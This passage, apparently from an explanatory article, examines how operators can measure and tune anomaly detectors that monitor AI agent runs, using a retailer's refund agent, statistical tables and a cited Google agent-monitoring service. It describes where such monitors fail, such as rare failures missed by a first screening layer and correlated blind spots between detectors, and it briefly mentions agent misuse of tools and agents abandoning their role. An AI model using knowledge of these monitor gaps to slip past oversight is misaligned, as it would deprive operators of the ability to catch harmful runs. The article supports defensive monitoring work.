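The requirement falls if several bad runs stand out at once, because the procedure then allows each of them a larger p-value.

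| Bad runs that score above every trusted run | Trusted runs needed for 10,000 runs at a 10% rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 |
| 10 | 9,999 |
| 50 | 1,999 |

With fewer trusted runs, the procedure usually flags nothing. One of Hennhöfer and Preisach's examples has 1,000 trusted runs and 1,000 test runs, and five of the test runs are anomalous. Even a perfect detector would find only 3.1% of these anomalies on average, but it would find all of them if there were ten.

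A better procedure would not remove the problem. In *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, Mary and Roquain (2021) prove that when trusted cases are much scarcer than the cases to test, no procedure can in general both control false discoveries and detect nearly as many anomalies as an ideal procedure based on the exact distribution of normal scores.

All the p-values also depend on the same trusted runs, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, so an unlucky set can make them all too small at once. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. However, in one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations with 1,000 trusted runs, the rate exceeded the intended 10% for 31% of the possible trusted sets. A correction that guards against unlucky sets reduced the share of anomalies found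 from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 trusted runs, it reduced the share only from 61% to 48%.

Even with enough trusted runs, a detector will miss bad runs if it ranks too many good runs above them. It needs high recall at very low false-alarm rates, which AUROC mostly does not measure. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.9, and one found 49.5% of the anomalies while the other found 0.02%. In their tests on real data, an isolation forest with an AUROC of 0.970 on handwritten digits found 4.2% of the anomalies, while another detector with an AUROC of 0.867 on satellite data found 33.5%.

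The retailer could reduce the number of trusted runs it needs by testing each day's runs separately. With about 1,430 runs a day, it would need roughly 14,300 trusted runs to make a single discovery. It would have to fix the daily batches in advance, because choosing them after seeing the p-values would invalidate the guarantee.

### Why most alerts are false

Most operators will have too few trusted runs to control the false discovery rate, so they will set a plain false-alarm rate and accept whatever precision results. If a share *π* of runs is bad, and the detector has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

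precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one, assuming that 10 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly runs are bad and that a reviewer needs five minutes per alert.

| | 10% false alarms, 60% recall | 1% false alarms, 30% recall |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 999 | 100 |
| Real alerts | 6 | 3 |
| Bad runs missed | 4 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Reading time | 84 hours | 9 hours |
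| Reading time per bad run found | 14 hours | 3 hours |

Someone reading runs at random would need about 83 hours to find each bad run, so both thresholds save a lot of work even though nearly every alert is false. The stricter threshold is far more efficient but misses more bad runs.

Precision can look much better in a published test than it would where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif report a precision of 98% for their combined detector at a 10% false-alarm rate, in a test where 87% of runs had failed. They calculate that the same detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise these figures to 38% and 10%.

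### Ranking runs or blocking them

At these levels of precision, a detector should normally rank runs for people to review. Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the team can handle. If the retailer's reviewers can read 200 runs a week, they can read the 200 with the highest scores.

With a ranking, though, the reviewers check the same number of runs every week, whether two runs are bad or 900. The retailer should therefore also count the runs that score above a fixed threshold and investigate when that count jumps.

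Blocking makes sense only if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of stopping good runs. At a precision of 2.9%, the detector stops about 33 good runs for every bad one. If each wrong stop costs $5 in staff time and goodwill, a bad run would have to cost at least $167 for blocking to break even. The retailer might therefore hold a $900 refund until a person approves it, but let a $30 refund through and review it later. It should first check the detector's precision among large refunds, which may be lower than the average.

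Stopping an agent can also make its work worse. Gao cites research in which interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce an agent's success rate. Before letting a detector block anything, the retailer should test both the detector and what happens after a stop on stored requests. A fixed rule is a better basis for blocking than an anomaly score when the retailer can describe the forbidden action exactly.

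### Sampling the runs that raised no alert

Reviewing alerts measures precision but not how many bad runs raised no alert. Planted test cases measure recall only for the types of anomaly they include. To estimate misses on live traffic, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

Finding no bad runs in a random sample of unflagged runs does not show that the detector missed none. If 1% of unflagged runs were bad, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. By the "rule of three", if a random sample of *n* runs contains no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 unflagged runs.

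In the worked example with 50 bad runs, the detector caught 40 and missed the other ten, which were among the 9,800 unflagged runs. A sample of 300 unflagged runs would contain none of those ten about 73% of the time. From such a sample, the retailer could conclude only that the detector had missed between zero and about 98 bad runs, so its recall could be from 29% to 100%. To rule out ten or more misses with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 unflagged runs and find no bad runs.

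The limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they notice only half, perhaps because an invented reason for a refund sounds plausible, the limit doubles to 2%. Giving reviewers the delivery date and the returns policy may therefore improve the estimate more than a larger sample would.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The retailer divides the unflagged runs into groups, or strata, and reads a larger share of those where it expects more misses or worse harm. It then scales up the result for each group:

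estimated misses = Σ (runs in group × bad runs found / runs read)

| Unflagged runs | Number | Read | Bad runs found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds just below the threshold | 500 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Other refunds | 2,400 | 150 | 1 | 16 |
| Lookups and address changes | 6,900 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 26 |

Ignoring the groups would give an estimate of 98 misses (3/300 of 9,800), which is too high because the reviewers deliberately read more of the risky runs. The zero in the third row is uncertain. The reviewers read only 50 of these runs, so up to 5.8% of lookups and address changes, or about 400 runs, could be bad. Stratified sampling therefore saves effort only if the retailer is roughly right about where the misses are, and it should never leave out a group.

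### Comparing the finds of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two detectors allow a similar estimate. If reviewers confirm *a* bad runs among the first detector's alerts and *b* among the second's, and *c* of these are in both lists, then

estimated total = *ab*/*c*

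The formula assumes that the second detector is equally likely to catch a bad run whether or not the first one caught it. This was false for the 144 known failures on which Naagarajan and Streif compared activations with text embeddings, and the formula's estimate is too low. Activations caught 80 failures, text caught 90, and both caught 62, so the estimated total is 80 × 90/62, or about 116. The two detectors together found 108 different failures, so an operator without labels would have concluded that they had missed about eight, when they had actually missed 36.

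The estimate is too low because the same failures tended to be easy for both detectors to catch. The text detector caught 78% of the failures that the activation detector caught, but only 44% of those that the activation detector missed. Detectors with different specialities would cause the opposite error. If one found only long runs and the other only odd combinations, they would catch few of the same failures, and the estimated total would be far too high.

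A random sample avoids this bias, because the chance that a reviewer reads a run doesn't depend on how obvious its fault is. If random reading turned up 12 bad runs and the detector had flagged nine of them, its estimated recall would be 75%. But when 0.5% of runs are bad, finding 12 requires reading about 2,400 runs. Comparing two detectors takes much less reading. If even the estimate from that comparison, which is probably too low, implies many misses, the retailer needs a better detector.

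### Quality measures that need no labels

Several measures aim to judge a detector from its scores and the data alone, without anyone reading runs. IREOS trains a separate classifier for every run to find out how easily it can tell that run apart from all the others. It then checks whether the detector gives high scores to the runs that are easy to separate:

IREOS = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is how separable run *i* is, and *wᵢ* is a weight based on its anomaly score. Suppose a log has one odd run with a separability of 0.95 and one ordinary run with 0.20. A detector that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.875, and one that reverses the weights scores 0.275. The full measure averages this over several classifier settings. For the retailer's log, it requires 10,000 classifiers per setting. It also requires a rough estimate of how large any groups of similar anomalies are, because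 the members of a group are hard to separate from one another.

*How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016) uses mass-volume curves, which show how large a region a detector needs to enclose a given share of the data, such as 95%. A smaller region is better because it means the detector has found where the data are dense. Excess-mass curves are similar, but subtract a penalty for volume from the share enclosed.

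The paper notes that the mass-volume approach is equivalent to testing a detector on artificial anomalies scattered evenly through the space, so a good result is weak evidence that the detector catches other types of anomaly. For example, a detector could draw a tight boundary around the refunds and still miss a lookup that takes as many steps and seconds as a refund.

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such measures pick good detectors. Each of 39 datasets had 297 candidates, made up of eight detectors with different settings. IREOS, the mass-volume and excess-mass measures, and a group of measures borrowed from clustering did not do significantly better than random choice. Four other methods, which are based on agreement among the candidates, beat random choice but were no better than an isolation forest with random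 settings.

The test is less conclusive for mass-volume curves, because Ma and colleagues measured the spread of the scores, not the volume of a region in the data as in the 2016 paper. Still, the retailer has little reason to choose a detector by any of these measures. Agreement has an additional weakness. If most candidates miss the same type of anomaly, the one that agrees with them most will probably miss it too. Planted runs and a random sample take more work, but they test the detector on the retailer's own problem.

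### Reviewing alerts in layers

Reviewers can save time by handling similar alerts together. If 60 alerts involve the same tool and error and nearly the same number of steps, they can appear as one item with a count of 60. But reading a few runs may not be enough to clear the whole group. If half of the 60 runs are bad, three runs picked at random have a 12% chance of all being harmless. The retailer should read more runs from groups that involve money, and look at runs from different days and customers.

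Another way to save time is to screen all runs with a cheap detector and send only the unusual ones to a language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a language-model judge in this way, since calling one for every check is expensive. Google sells a similar arrangement to companies that run agents on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

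1. Statistical and small machine-learning models look for outliers and filter out most ordinary traffic.
2. A more thorough analysis examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A closer analysis covers individual tool calls and their parameters.

Google's agent security service was in private preview on September 17, 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). It works on logs and traces outside the agent's process, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but an alert may come too late to stop an action. Customers have to record the full text of prompts and replies, and the agent must use Google's runtime and development kit.

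Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the whole catalogue. The pattern is unusual, though it may involve no error and break no explicit policy. Whether it is harmful depends on facts that the statistics don't include, such as whether the user is a warehouse manager or a competitor.

Adding layers reduces false alerts, but later layers can't recover bad runs that the first layer misses. Suppose the retailer's first layer has 10% false alarms and 60% recall, and passes on 999 good runs and six bad ones. A language model then flags 90% of those bad runs and clears 60% of the good ones, leaving reviewers with about five real alerts and 400 false ones. Solomon and colleagues measured about the same reduction in false alerts for LumiMAS. Overall recall falls from 60% to 54%. Clearing 95% of the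 good runs instead would leave only 50 false alerts, but wouldn't change recall. The retailer should therefore also send some randomly chosen runs straight to the later layers, including runs that the first layer didn't flag.

The second layer might also dismiss a strange run if it checks sessions against a list of threats and the run fits none of them. Google Cloud lists five categories of threat, including tool misuse, agents that abandon their role and excessive use of resources. Pogorelec reports that Google also plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test these detectors on past traffic. That would be useful for problems a customer already knows about. For others, the retailer could ask the model to report what is unusual about a run before judging whether it is harmful.

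### Using reviewers' verdicts

The retailer should label each reviewed run both as unusual or not and as harmful or not. An unusual but harmless run can be a correct detection and still waste a reviewer's time, and a single "false alarm" button would not distinguish it from a run that was not unusual.

The retailer can use confirmed bad runs to train a classifier or write a fixed rule. Either will find repeats of a known fault much more reliably than an anomaly score, but it should run alongside the label-free detector. Reviewers mostly see runs that the detector has flagged, so a classifier trained on their verdicts learns mainly to recognise faults the detector could already find. If the retailer then reviewed only the classifier's alerts, it would stop collecting examples of other faults.

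One safeguard is to reserve some of the reviewers' time for randomly chosen unflagged runs. Of 200 reviews a week, the retailer might use 70 for known problems, 80 for the runs ranked highest by the label-free detectors and 50 for the random sample. After six weeks the sample would contain 300 runs, enough to set an upper limit of 1% on the share of unflagged runs with problems, provided reviewers found none and the agent had not changed in the meantime.

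When a reviewer judges an alert harmless, any rule that silences similar alerts should be narrow. For example, if one long refund was caused by a customer with 40 returns, a rule that ignores all long refunds would also hide an agent stuck in a loop. A narrower rule could ignore long refunds only when each call concerns a different item, and it should expire after a few months so that someone looks at it again.

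Adding harmless alerts to the trusted runs can also distort the threshold. Suppose the retailer has 2,000 randomly chosen trusted runs and adds the 160 harmless runs that raised alerts in one week. All 160 have high scores, so high scores become far more common among the trusted runs than among good runs in general. A threshold meant to flag 1% of good runs would then flag only about 0.2%, and would miss more bad runs. The retailer can instead take a random sample of traffic, use the verdicts to remove harmful runs, and set the threshold on the rest, where harmless but unusual runs are as common as they are in normal traffic.
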